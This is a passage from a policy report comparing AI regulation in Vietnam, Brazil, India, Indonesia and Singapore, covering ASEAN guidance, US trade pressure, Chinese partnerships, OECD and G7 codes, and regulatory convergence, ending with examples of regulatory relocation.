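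The AI provisions seem to be weaker still. Kao said in Shanghai that members had used DEFA to identify areas for cooperation on emerging technologies, particularly AI. A duty to cooperate can be legally binding and still be almost impossible to break, and it would not require a company that trains a model in Malaysia to test that model.

The rules on source code may matter more for AI. Singapore's trade ministry listed source code protection among the new areas the agreement covers, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. In other trade agreements, such rules usually stop governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over their code in order to sell in the country, with exceptions for regulators conducting investigations. Vietnam's AI law assumes that officials will sometimes receive source code. If DEFA's exceptions are narrow, ASEAN's only binding text touching on AI could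 restrict inspectors rather than developers.

Supporters say the agreement could help raise the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030 (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*). That looks very optimistic. Google, Temasek and Bain & Company put the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and expect it to pass $1 trillion only by 2035. If both sets of figures measure the same thing, reaching $2 trillion by 2030 would take growth of more than 50% a year.

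Enforcement is uncertain too. ASEAN has had a formal process for settling trade disputes since 1996, but members have apparently never taken a case all the way through it. When the Philippines challenged Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes, it went to the World Trade Organization instead.

### The case for soft law, and what members did

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that ASEAN's members are so unequal. Singapore has an AI safety institute and a central bank that can supervise the use of AI in detail, while Myanmar is in a civil war. Only six of the then ten members had national AI policies in July 2024, according to ASEAN's business bulletin. A law like Europe's would need assessors and inspectors that several members do not have, and even the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. Guidance is also quick to revise, as ASEAN showed when it expanded its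 own to cover generative AI.

But voluntary guidance is least effective against the people most likely to cause harm. Criminal gangs that run online scams from compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar use deepfakes to deceive victims in other countries, and they will not carry out voluntary risk assessments. Victims in Singapore or Vietnam need police forces and platforms in several countries to act together, which calls for firmer commitments. DEFA includes cooperation against online scams, so a binding text may help here. Kao warned in Shanghai that the longer AI develops without universal rules, the harder it will be to steer.

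Members' actions are a fair test of the Guide's influence. Vietnam endorsed it with the others in February 2024 and passed a binding AI law 22 months later. The law's main mechanisms came largely from Europe. One feature resembles the Guide: the law's high-risk list mostly excludes software whose decisions a person approves, and the Guide also makes human involvement central to managing risk. But this idea is common in AI policy, so the drafters could have found it elsewhere.

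Vietnam went beyond the Guide more than it followed it. This broke no commitment, because the Guide does not restrict national law. Indonesia's unsigned ethics regulation would go beyond the Guide too, by adding a tier of unacceptable uses. Indonesia's block on Grok was also a national decision, not an ASEAN one.

Of the three ASEAN members covered here, only Singapore has policies that closely match the Guide, because ASEAN copied Singapore's approach. The Guide has probably had more influence on smaller members that had no AI guidance of their own. Brunei's technology regulator, for example, drafted a national guide with nearly the same title in 2024.

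Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and its plans suggest that ASEAN's approach will change little. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, chose "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as the theme, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) reports that the government wants to help smaller firms adopt shared AI tools and use data across borders.

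## How American trade terms and Chinese partnerships press on these rules

Most of these governments write their digital rules while negotiating with the United States about something else, usually tariffs. If a country sells shoes or furniture to Americans, or wants American chips and data centres, American negotiators can ask it to drop a digital tax or relax a data rule in return for better terms.

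On 25 November 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade deals and investigates foreign trade practices, proposed tariffs on 14 economies for producing more goods than markets need. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists a rate of up to 35% for Vietnam, or 20% if it concludes a trade agreement with the United States. Such an agreement would also lower India's rate from 25% to 17% and Singapore's from 20% to 10%. The tariffs are not yet in effect, and comments close on 5 January 2027. The investigation was about factories, but the agreements that bring the lower rates can also contain digital terms.

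| Country | American tariff on its goods | Digital terms | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Up to 18% proposed | Data transfers to the United States, digital taxes, source code, payments to news publishers | Signed, not in force |
| Vietnam | Up to 35% proposed, 20% with an agreement | Customs duties on electronic transmissions, data transfers | Framework for an agreement |
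| India | Up to 25% proposed, 17% with an agreement | Rules still to be negotiated | No agreement |
| Singapore | Up to 20% proposed, 10% with an agreement | Ban on customs duties for digital products, in a free trade agreement of 2004 | In force |
| Brazil | 25% on certain goods | No agreement; the United States objects to its digital trade and payment policies | Tariff in force |

### What the Supreme Court changed

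In 2025 President Donald Trump set most of these tariffs by declaring national emergencies under a 1977 statute, which let him raise a country's rate within days. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the statute does not authorise tariffs, as Hickey reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (2026). Trump replaced them with a temporary global tariff under a different law, which could last only 150 days. The American Society of International Law says he announced a rate of 10%, while the Jakarta law firm Makarim & Taira S., in *Hard-Boiled Wonderland* (2026), puts the April rate at 15%.

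The longer-term replacement is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR impose tariffs after finding that a foreign practice is unreasonable and burdens American commerce. USTR opened the overcapacity cases in March. According to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026), USTR had already said that such cases would address many of the issues behind the old tariffs.

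Section 301 is slower, because USTR has to investigate, take comments and publish its reasons, so a tariff threat on social media is less frightening than it was in 2025. But the resulting tariffs are probably safer in court, and Congress can do little about them. The Democrats' new majority can scrutinise Trump's tariffs but mostly cannot override his veto (Lawder, 2026, *Democrats gain influence over trade agenda but impact may be limited*).

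The ruling also unsettled agreements that governments had made to avoid the old tariffs. Malaysia said its agreement was no longer valid. Indonesia, which had signed the day before the ruling, did not withdraw.

### What Indonesia signed

The *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) is the most detailed of the texts, and its digital commitments fall almost entirely on Indonesia. Indonesia may not impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, or customs duties on electronic transmissions. It must also consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

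An annex requires Indonesia to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately. A hospital in Surabaya that used a model on American servers to summarise patients' records would then not need the binding safeguards or patient consent that Indonesia's data law otherwise requires for sending data abroad. It would still have to follow the law's other rules on health data.

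Normally a regulator would examine American law before reaching that conclusion. Makarim & Taira S. expect Indonesia's data protection authority to do this, but the government has yet to set it up. The agreement would thus decide the question before the authority exists. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because it found the American safeguards too weak. An Indonesian authority that reached the same view would put its own government in breach of the agreement.

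Indonesia first promised the recognition in July 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In USTR's *US-Indonesia Deal Draws Praise*, the Business Software Alliance, which lobbies for software companies, said the trade deal reflected reforms it had prioritized for nearly a decade.

*Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered*, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, overstates the agreement's limits when it objects that Indonesian authorities could not review algorithms and source code as a condition for market access. The agreement does rule out a general requirement, but Article 3.4 lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection. Officials could still ask for the code of a lending program after complaints of bias, for example.

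The article may matter more for the most capable models. It forbids Indonesia to make "access to a particular technology" or other proprietary knowledge a condition for doing business. The exception for investigations mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. If Indonesia required developers to hand over a model's weights for testing before release, an American company could argue that the rule violated the article. A test that officials ran through the company's ordinary interface would be easier to defend. The American bills under discussion would give Washington much stronger powers over the same companies.

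Another commitment would stop Indonesia from requiring American platforms to support local news organisations through paid licences, profit-sharing or sharing user data. The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026) says this is widely seen as conflicting with a 2024 presidential regulation on platforms and journalism. Indriaswati Dyah, deputy chair of the committee that oversees the regulation, found it telling that the clause is in an annex. The annexes are as legally binding as the rest of the agreement.

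So far, none of these commitments binds Indonesia. Makarim & Taira S. explain that the agreement must first go to the House of Representatives, which decides whether it needs parliamentary approval. It then takes effect 90 days after the two governments notify each other that their procedures are complete. In August the government hoped to finish the process within the year (Ariesta, 2026, *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen*). In October the state news agency Antara still called the agreement "proposed" in *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026).

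Indonesia probably has less incentive now to finish the agreement, which sets a general tariff of 19%, with zero for certain products such as palm oil and cocoa. The rate in August was 10%, according to Antara's *Indonesia now faces 10 percent US reciprocal tariff* (2026), and the November proposal is 18%. Indonesian exporters without a zero rate would gain little from a promise of 19%, unless USTR set the 18% on the assumption that the agreement would go ahead. The agreement also leaves the United States free to add tariffs against practices it considers unfair. Indonesia's foreign ministry has said that the 18% is not final and that talks continue, as Akhir reports in *Trump Usulkan Tarif Impor 18 Persen untuk Indonesia* (2026).

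### Vietnam and India: talks without a final text

Vietnam and the United States announced a framework for a trade agreement in October 2025. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet* on the framework, Vietnam promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions and affirmed that it does not require licences for sending data abroad.

That second statement fits Vietnam's existing law on personal data, under which companies file their transfer assessments after they start sending data and do not need to wait for permission. In August 2026, ten months after the framework, ministers introduced the revenue-based fines for breaking the transfer rules. They did so in the middle of the talks, while Vietnam faced one of the highest tariff threats of any country. A final agreement could still soften the data rules. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners*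 (2026) describes that agreement as still under negotiation in late November.

India offers the clearest example of a digital rule dropped under American pressure, although the rule was a tax and had little to do with AI. In 2020 India introduced a 2% levy on foreign online sellers. In 2021 USTR found that the levy discriminated against American companies, and it announced tariffs on some Indian goods but suspended them. Later that year the two governments agreed on how to end the dispute, and India abolished the levy in August 2024. An older 6% levy on online advertising ended on 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced his worldwide tariffs.

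The threat, the settlement and the repeal of the 2% levy are on the public record. India probably dropped the advertising levy to please Washington, but that is an inference from the timing. If it was a concession, it gained India little, because by the end of August 2025 Indian goods faced American tariffs of 50%, half of that imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil.

In February 2026 India and the United States said they would negotiate digital trade rules as part of a wider agreement, but did not say what those rules would contain. They also said they expected more trade in data-centre processors. That same month, India's three-hour deadline for removing unlawful content took effect, and many of the platforms that must meet it are American. The prospect of a trade agreement evidently did not stop India from tightening rules it cared about.

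### Brazil kept its platform laws and got a tariff

Brazil is the only one of the five countries where the United States has imposed tariffs partly because of digital rules. USTR opened its investigation in July 2025 and a year later announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). It cited digital trade and electronic payments, along with tariff preferences for other countries, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. The duties began on 22 July, with exemptions for many agricultural, aerospace, energy and other products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026).

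The tariff has six official grounds, so nobody outside USTR can say how much of it is due to digital policy. Public Citizen's *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil's Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media* emphasises Brazil's social media rules and Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, while farmers who compete with Brazilian ethanol would presumably emphasise other grounds.

Brazil's digital legislation has mostly gone ahead anyway. Congress passed the law protecting children online in August 2025, weeks after Trump raised tariffs on Brazil, partly over court orders to American social networks. The law took effect in March 2026, during the Section 301 investigation. That month, in its annual report on trade barriers, USTR objected to Brazil's proposed digital competition law, according to The Rio Times (2026). The Chamber of Deputies passed the competition bill in early December,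 more than four months after the tariff began.

The competition bill is not yet law, and deputies may have softened it to limit the damage, but the threat did not keep it off the agenda. The US government may also be adjusting its position, since USTR invited comments in November on changes to the Brazilian tariff.

The United States does not appear to be responsible for the stalled AI bill. AI is not one of the six official grounds, and the reasons the Chamber's president gave for the delay in June were all domestic. Technology companies, some of them American, did lobby against parts of the bill, but that is not the same as pressure from the American government.

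### What China offers

China mainly offers membership, training and technology. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* lists training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among its attractions, and reports Li's warning about an AI "monopoly".

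The proposal received no formal approval that year. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation in Shanghai. Brazil is a founding member, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed for Indonesia. Neither account names India, Vietnam or Singapore, but neither lists all 29 signatories, so those countries may also have signed.

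The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, which would not require Brazil or Indonesia to change any law. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents a choice between a Chinese path of open-source technology and development and an American one centred on export controls. Indonesia has not treated it as a choice. In October, less than three months after signing in Shanghai, Airlangga told American investors in Jakarta that implementing the US trade agreement was central to expanding market access.

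Brazil, India and Indonesia also belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and Vietnam is a partner country. In a non-binding statement at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to lead global AI governance, supported open-source AI and endorsed fair payment for creators whose work AI companies use. Brazil hosted the summit, and its Senate had passed its own copyright rules seven months earlier, so BRICS more likely took the idea of paying creators from Brazil than the reverse.

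During that summit, Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on any country that aligned with what he called the group's anti-American policies. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, he can no longer impose such a tariff by declaring an emergency.

China's strongest influence may come through its products. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download, adapt and run them. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions had used American models.

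Open weights also make strict data rules easier to comply with. A Vietnamese insurer that runs a downloaded model on its own servers in Hanoi doesn't send customers' records abroad, so it has no transfer assessment to file, while a rival using an American company's online service does. Vietnam's data law therefore makes Chinese developers' open models more convenient, though it wasn't written for that purpose. If the United States persuaded Vietnam to loosen its transfer rules, American online services would lose one of their disadvantages.

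### The OECD and the G7's code

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, influences the rules of states that want to join. It opened accession talks with Brazil in 2022 and Indonesia in 2024. A candidate compares its laws with the OECD's standards, committees of member states examine the gaps, and all members must agree before the candidate can join.

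The OECD's main AI standard is a set of non-binding principles from 2019, revised in 2024, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability. They are too general to determine whether, say, a hiring tool is high-risk. The OECD's privacy guidelines are more demanding for Indonesia because they call for an enforcement authority with enough money and expertise. Accession to the OECD thus gives the government another reason to set up the data protection authority it lacks, under pressure from a group that includes the United States.

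The G7 group of rich democracies began a separate initiative, the Hiroshima AI Process, in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI systems should test their models, reduce risks before and after release, protect model weights and share information about incidents. Companies can publish answers to a common questionnaire that the OECD runs. India and Singapore belong to the wider group of countries that support the process.

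The code covers the companies that train powerful models, so on paper it fills a gap in Vietnam's law and Indonesia's drafts. But countries that join the supporters' group do not have to apply the code to companies on their territory. India joined in 2024, and eighteen months later its guidelines still placed no general testing duty on developers.

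## Whether the regimes are growing alike or apart

American trade terms, Chinese partnerships and the OECD's accession process push these governments in different directions. A company that sells the same product in all five countries has to deal with the combined result. For example, a foreign developer might offer three products: software that ranks job applicants, a chatbot that makes images of real people, and a frontier model that other firms' software can send requests to through a programming interface (API).

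### Software that ranks job applicants

None of the five countries requires developers of hiring software to obtain a permit or test the software for bias before selling it. Vietnam's high-risk list omits hiring, and its medium tier excludes tools for internal use, so hiring software is probably classed as low-risk there.

Most of the binding duties fall on employers and come from data protection law. Employers in Vietnam must file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of starting to process applicants' data, and another if they send applicants' records to a server abroad. Indonesian law also requires an assessment, but the agency meant to oversee it does not exist yet. Employers in Brazil need a legal basis and must tell applicants how they use the data. Employers in Singapore normally need consent. India's main duties begin only in May 2027.

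If hiring software rejects a qualified woman because it misread her CV, in Brazil she can demand a review, though another program may do the review. In Indonesia she can object if no human took part in the decision. In Vietnam and Singapore she can ask to see her data, which might reveal the mistake but does not oblige the employer to reconsider. Indian law gives her very little recourse now, and will not give her a right to an explanation even after May 2027.

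Fines for mishandling personal data range from about $114,000 for an ordinary violation in Vietnam to 10% of local turnover in Singapore. None of these fines applies to a bad ranking as such. Brazil's Bill 2338 and Indonesia's draft ethics regulation would both class the ranking software as high-risk, but neither is in force.

### A chatbot that makes images of real people

The requirements before launch differ more for the chatbot. In Vietnam the developer would probably have to grade it medium-risk, compile a dossier, declare it to the science ministry and put machine-readable marks in its images. India requires a prominent label, a permanent identifier where feasible, and technical measures against illegal images. Indonesia requires the service to register and keep prohibited material off its system. Brazil requires safer design if minors are likely to use the chatbot. Singapore requires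 nothing specific to AI images outside election periods.

If a woman finds a fake nude image of herself made by a chatbot, the response depends on the country. In India, the platform must remove the image within two hours of her complaint. Indonesia's ministry can block the entire service, as it did with Grok. In Vietnam, the developer must report the case to the authorities if it counts as a serious incident, within 72 hours if it is urgent. Singaporean officials can order the removal of criminal content. Brazil's law on protecting children online applies only to minors, so an adult must rely on older civil and internet law.

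The penalties also differ in kind. In India, a platform can lose its immunity for what users post, while in Indonesia a developer can lose access to the whole market. Vietnam can suspend a system but has no fines in force under its AI law. Brazil's children's law caps fines at R$50 million (about $8.9 million) per violation, and a company that defies a removal order in Singapore can be fined up to S$1 million.

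### A frontier model sold through an API

None of the five countries requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before selling access to them. Vietnam requires a startup that builds a product on such a model to classify the product, but the classification does not cover the model itself. Brazil's bill would require a check for systemic risk. Singapore and India offer voluntary guidance, and Indonesia's drafts have no separate tier for frontier models.

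If a customer used the model to break into an Indian company, the victim would have six hours to report the attack to the national response team. Vietnam's law could require the developer to fix or suspend a system that caused a serious incident, if the law applies to suppliers abroad. Singapore's central bank would expect a bank to take responsibility for its own use of the model. Indonesia could block the model, but none of these governments has any other penalty that would worry the developer much.

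The five regimes are most alike in their rules for the product they regulate least. Their residents still get some protection from rules elsewhere, because a developer will usually sell the same model in Jakarta that it tested under European rules or described in safety reports for California.

### The regimes side by side

| | Vietnam | Brazil | India | Indonesia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
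| Legal force | General AI law in force | AI bill stalled; data, child safety and election rules bind | Voluntary AI guidelines; platform rules bind | AI drafts unsigned; data and blocking rules bind | Voluntary AI frameworks; narrow laws bind |
| Duties by risk | Three tiers; 46 high-risk systems | None yet; bill has banned and high-risk uses | None | None yet; draft has three tiers | Advice only |
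| Reach over foreign firms | Unclear under AI law; data fines reach them | Data law covers people in Brazil | Platforms that serve Indian users | Any service Indonesians can open | Data collected in Singapore; removal orders |
| Labelling of AI content | Machine-readable marks; visible labels on realistic fakes | Election campaigns only | Visible labels and identifiers | None in force | None; ban on fakes of candidates in election periods |
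| Data transfers | Assessment within 60 days of starting | Adequate destination or approved safeguards | Free unless the government restricts them | Adequate destination, safeguards or consent | Comparable protection, for instance by contract |
| General-purpose models | Not classified | No duties yet; bill adds a systemic risk check | Voluntary | No separate tier, even in draft | Voluntary |
| Enforcer | Science ministry; Ministry of Public Security | Data protection authority; electoral court | IT ministry; Data Protection Board | Communications ministry | Data and media regulators; central bank |
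| Top fine | 5% of revenue for transfer breaches; none set under the AI law | R$50 million per violation | ₹250 crore (about $27 million) from May 2027 | 2% of revenue | 10% of local turnover or S$1 million, whichever is higher |

The fines in the bottom row come from data protection and child safety laws. MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* reports that lawmakers dropped the revenue-based fines in the draft AI law. Vietnam therefore adopted the European classification without the fines that give it much of its force.

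### Shared principles and shared words

The five governments agree most on principles. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) searched 205 countries, found 95 with a national AI strategy and analysed 74 strategies available in English. It recorded which goals, approaches and principles each strategy contained and compared the counts by year of publication. Of the 74 strategies, 68 include ethical use of AI and 71 include support for national research. Only 23 name human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation.

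Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence": governments adopt similar high-level language but choose different ways to act on it. Their counts cannot show how similar the laws are, because they are based on strategies, which commit governments to very little. They also include both original and updated strategies, so countries that revise their strategies frequently have more influence on the results.

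A country's AI strategy can differ widely from its lawmaking, as Brazil shows. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services, and grouped the texts with similar profiles. They grouped Brazil with the United States, and India and Singapore with China. Yet Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that draws heavily on Europe, and Singapore's voluntary advice on generative AI is very different from China's binding rules. Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that a country's position depends partly on which document represents it.

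European influence is easy to see in the legal vocabulary. Baker McKenzie calls Vietnam's law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". But the same term can cover different things. "High-risk" includes hiring software in the EU Act, in Brazil's bill and probably in Indonesia's draft. Vietnam's law doesn't class hiring software as high-risk, but it does include software that allocates boarding gates. Singapore leaves each company to judge the risk itself.

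South Korea's AI law also borrows European terms such as "risk" and "transparency", but it does not require the EU's heavy checks before launch, and it caps fines at about €21,000, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect* by the American think tank CEPA. CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, and attributed the lack of imitators to the EU AI Act's complexity, its timing and the cost of conformity assessments. CEPA did not consider Vietnam, which has since become the clearest counterexample. But Vietnam kept its list of high-risk uses short and narrow, which fits CEPA's explanation about cost.

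In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) argues that the AI Act is mostly procedural and open-ended, and that its influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance than the export of a finished rulebook. In experimentalist governance, different bodies pursue broad common goals by their own methods and learn from the results. This describes Vietnam and Brazil fairly well, though the learning part fits less well because the EU postponed its high-risk duties before anyone could learn from them.

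### Shared duties

Databases of legal texts give a more detailed picture than strategies do. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, broke down 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions into 74 kinds of requirement, using the OECD's AI principles as a common frame. They found three layers of difference:

- governments give the principles different priority;
- governments that share a principle often pick different requirements to carry it out;
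- governments that pick the same requirement differ in the details, which makes it hard to comply with both at once.

Labelling in India and Vietnam is an example of the third layer. Both countries require marks on realistic AI-generated images. India also requires checks by large platforms, while Vietnam splits the work between provider and deployer. A developer that studied both sets of rules could meet them with one careful design.

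Giardini and Fritz finished their comparison in June 2024, before either of those rules existed. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents from eight jurisdictions as of August 2026, but includes only two of the five countries, India and Singapore. It assesses how precisely a text describes a practice separately from whether anyone must follow it, so Singapore can score well on precision and poorly on obligation. This sensibly avoids treating a detailed voluntary framework as equivalent to a law, but the method covers only what governments put on paper.

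Counts of bills are even less reliable. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) lists Brazil among the six jurisdictions that have introduced the most AI laws, but most of those bills never became binding.

Companies can also spread rules without any government copying them. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the EU Act in their disclosures. Of the firms that cited it, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 firms, or 3% of the sample, which is weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than the 47% figure alone. North America, Asia and the rest of Europe account for about 92% of these firms, leaving around eight for all other regions, including Latin America.

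Some of these firms are also legally required to comply, because the AI Act binds any company that sells AI in Europe. The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this extraterritorial reach of European law as a separate kind of Brussels effect. The analysis is better evidence about frontier models. It records that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models to keep their access to the European market. The same companies supply many of the models that firms in these five countries use.

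### Shared enforcement

On paper, the regimes differ most in enforcement, but the main interventions so far have been similar. Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on users' posts, Indonesia blocked Grok, and Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against scams on Facebook. In each case, officials used a data or online content law against an American company that runs a social network. Vietnam, the only one of the five countries with a general AI law, has no publicly recorded penalty under it.

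These cases took days or weeks, but building an enforcement system takes years. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* points to Brazil's data protection law, which Congress passed in 2018. The authority began work in 2020, and the first notable fine came in 2023. The law firm concludes that meaningful enforcement of an AI law might not start until 2030 or later, even if Congress had approved the bill in 2026. This may be too pessimistic, because the authority already exists and moved quickly against Meta, but the bill would give it much more to do.

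The gap is wider in Indonesia. Heru Sutadi, who directs a technology institute in Jakarta, sees the country as broadly in line with global trends on ethics and risk but says it must strengthen technical standards, audits and talent, according to ANTARA News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026). A legal duty to audit algorithms would have little effect without people able to do the audits.

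### The argument over direction

People who think the regimes are converging can point to changes since the start of 2024, when none of the five countries had a general AI law or a general duty to label AI-generated content. Vietnam has since adopted both. India now requires labels and is considering a law, Brazil's Senate has passed its bill, and the Indonesian House has put an AI bill on its agenda for 2027. Singapore's ministers now compare AI with aviation, an industry with mandatory safety rules.

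Labelling rules are the best evidence for the view that the regimes are growing alike, because they require companies to do nearly the same thing in different countries. China, South Korea and the EU also have labelling or transparency rules for AI-generated content. Common tests could come next, since Singapore is promoting an international testing standard and Vietnam already lets providers reuse documents that meet international standards.

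The opposing view is that governments are passing similar-looking laws for different purposes. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a Brussels think tank's comparison of major powers and the EU, finds that they share broadly the same objectives, from preventing harm to digital sovereignty, but differ in their priorities and trade-offs. The same is true of the five countries covered here. Vietnam's law emphasizes digital sovereignty more than the EU's does, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework*. Brazil's bill is based on the rights of people affected by AI. India, Indonesia and Singapore mostly want to spread AI through the economy.

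The purpose of a law or bill matters most where its text is vague. A Vietnamese official and a Brazilian judge could both review software that sorts welfare claimants, and their reviews would differ even if the developer gave them similar documentation. The official would work under a law that permits systems with a certificate to infer a person's ethnicity for administrative decisions, while the judge would work under a bill that lets the claimant contest the result.

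PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different* describes the same divergence across the wider region. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam all passed AI laws within about 13 months, but took sharply different approaches. New laws can make countries' regimes less alike than they were when none of them had an AI law.

On balance, the five countries' rules are growing alike in their terminology and in how they treat fake images, but not yet in what happens to a person whom an AI system has wronged. Three pending texts could change this. If Brazil and Indonesia adopted their drafts unchanged, both would class the hiring software as high-risk and require an assessment of its effects. If India's promised law did the same, three very large markets would require an assessment that none of them requires today. Singapore would then probably be the exception, and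 Vietnam could join the three by adding hiring to its list.

### What matters to a company that sells everywhere

Some differences between the regimes only create extra work for a company. It can build a labelling system that meets the strictest rule and use it in all five countries at little extra cost. Barbieri Advogados advises clients to treat the EU Act as a baseline, because a programme that complies with it would meet most of the requirements in Brazil's bill. That advice is reasonable for risk management and record-keeping, though the European high-risk duties that make up most of the baseline do not start until December 2027.

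Other differences affect how the company operates, and documentation prepared for Brussels would help little with them. To meet India's two-hour deadline, the company needs staff on duty at night who can judge whether an image is fake. Vietnam's transfer rules can make it simpler to run a model in the country than to serve it from abroad, and the 5% fine makes a mistake expensive. Indonesia's power to block means the company needs someone in Jakarta whom the ministry can reach quickly.

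The hardest differences to deal with are those that prevent a company from offering the same product everywhere. Indonesia prohibits content that "disturbs the public", which could include material that Brazilian law protects. A company that applied the Indonesian rule worldwide would censor Brazilians, so it would have to run different filters in different countries. Training data could become a similar problem. Singapore lets developers analyse copyrighted works without paying, but those who sell models in Brazil would still have to pay if Brazil's Congress required payment for models trained abroad.

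### Could technical standards bridge the laws?

Technical standards, which are agreed methods for tasks such as measuring an error rate or attaching a record of origin to an image, can make compliance cheaper even where laws differ. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore tests a developer's hiring software for bias against women. If regulators in Brazil and Vietnam accepted the test method, the developer would not need to repeat the test for each. Global Trade Alert says that over half of the requirements in eleven AI rulebooks concern either compliance and transparency or design and testing standards, so the potential savings are considerable.

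But a test method, such as Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, leaves others to decide how much bias is acceptable. A standard cannot give a rejected applicant a right to human review, change a deadline for removing content, or determine whether a foreign supplier falls under Vietnamese law. It is also voluntary until a law or contract refers to it.

Standards for marking AI-generated images are the most promising area for convergence. Vietnam's machine-readable marks and India's identifiers both need a technical format, and C2PA, an open format supported by several large technology companies, already exists. It attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A single format would let a platform in Mumbai recognise an image that a chatbot in Hanoi had marked. A screenshot removes the record, however, so regulators who want a "permanent" identifier may also want a watermark in the image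 itself.

Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) held six roundtables with experts and recommend this sort of cooperation in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*. They advise ASEAN's members to harmonise their approaches rather than impose uniform rules. This suits ASEAN, which decides by consensus, and governments could adopt common test methods more easily than common law. The obstacle is that each government would have to trust tests it did not run, and so far only Singapore has spent years building the tools and testing firms that could earn such trust.

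## Whether companies can use these states to escape stricter rules

A company facing strict AI rules in one country may be able to move the regulated activity to another. All five countries look like possible destinations because their rules are light or unfinished. Whether a move would help depends on what the company moves.

Training is the easiest part of AI development to move abroad, because it can happen in any data centre with enough chips and produces a file that the developer can copy anywhere. Personal data is harder to move, since privacy laws usually protect people wherever their data goes. A Vietnamese insurer that sends its customer records to Singapore, for example, triggers Vietnam's transfer rules. A developer can also move the servers that answer users, but the ministry in Jakarta can still block people in Indonesia from using a chatbot hosted in Malaysia.

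### When moving pays

Moving pays only if the company's savings on compliance exceed the cost of relocating plus the profit lost in the market it leaves. Two examples with invented numbers show how this works.

Suppose a Berlin firm sells hiring software and earns $10 million a year from European customers. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties start, they will cost the firm $2 million a year. Moving to Singapore would cost $3 million, and the firm would still have to pay the $2 million a year because the Act covers anyone who sells in the EU. It could avoid the duties by giving up its European customers, but it would lose $10 million a year to save $2 million, and it could do that without leaving Berlin.

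Suppose Brazil's Congress passes the disputed duty to pay for copyrighted training material, and a developer in São Paulo would owe $30 million. Training in Singapore, where copyright law allows this use without payment, would add $5 million to the developer's costs. If the duty covers only training inside Brazil, the developer would save $25 million by moving the training and keep its Brazilian customers, but if it covers every model sold in Brazil, the developer would still owe the $30 million.

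| First-year figures, $ million | Compliance saved | Relocation cost | Profit lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin firm moves, keeps selling in Europe | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Berlin firm moves and leaves the European market | 2 | 3 | 10 | −11 |
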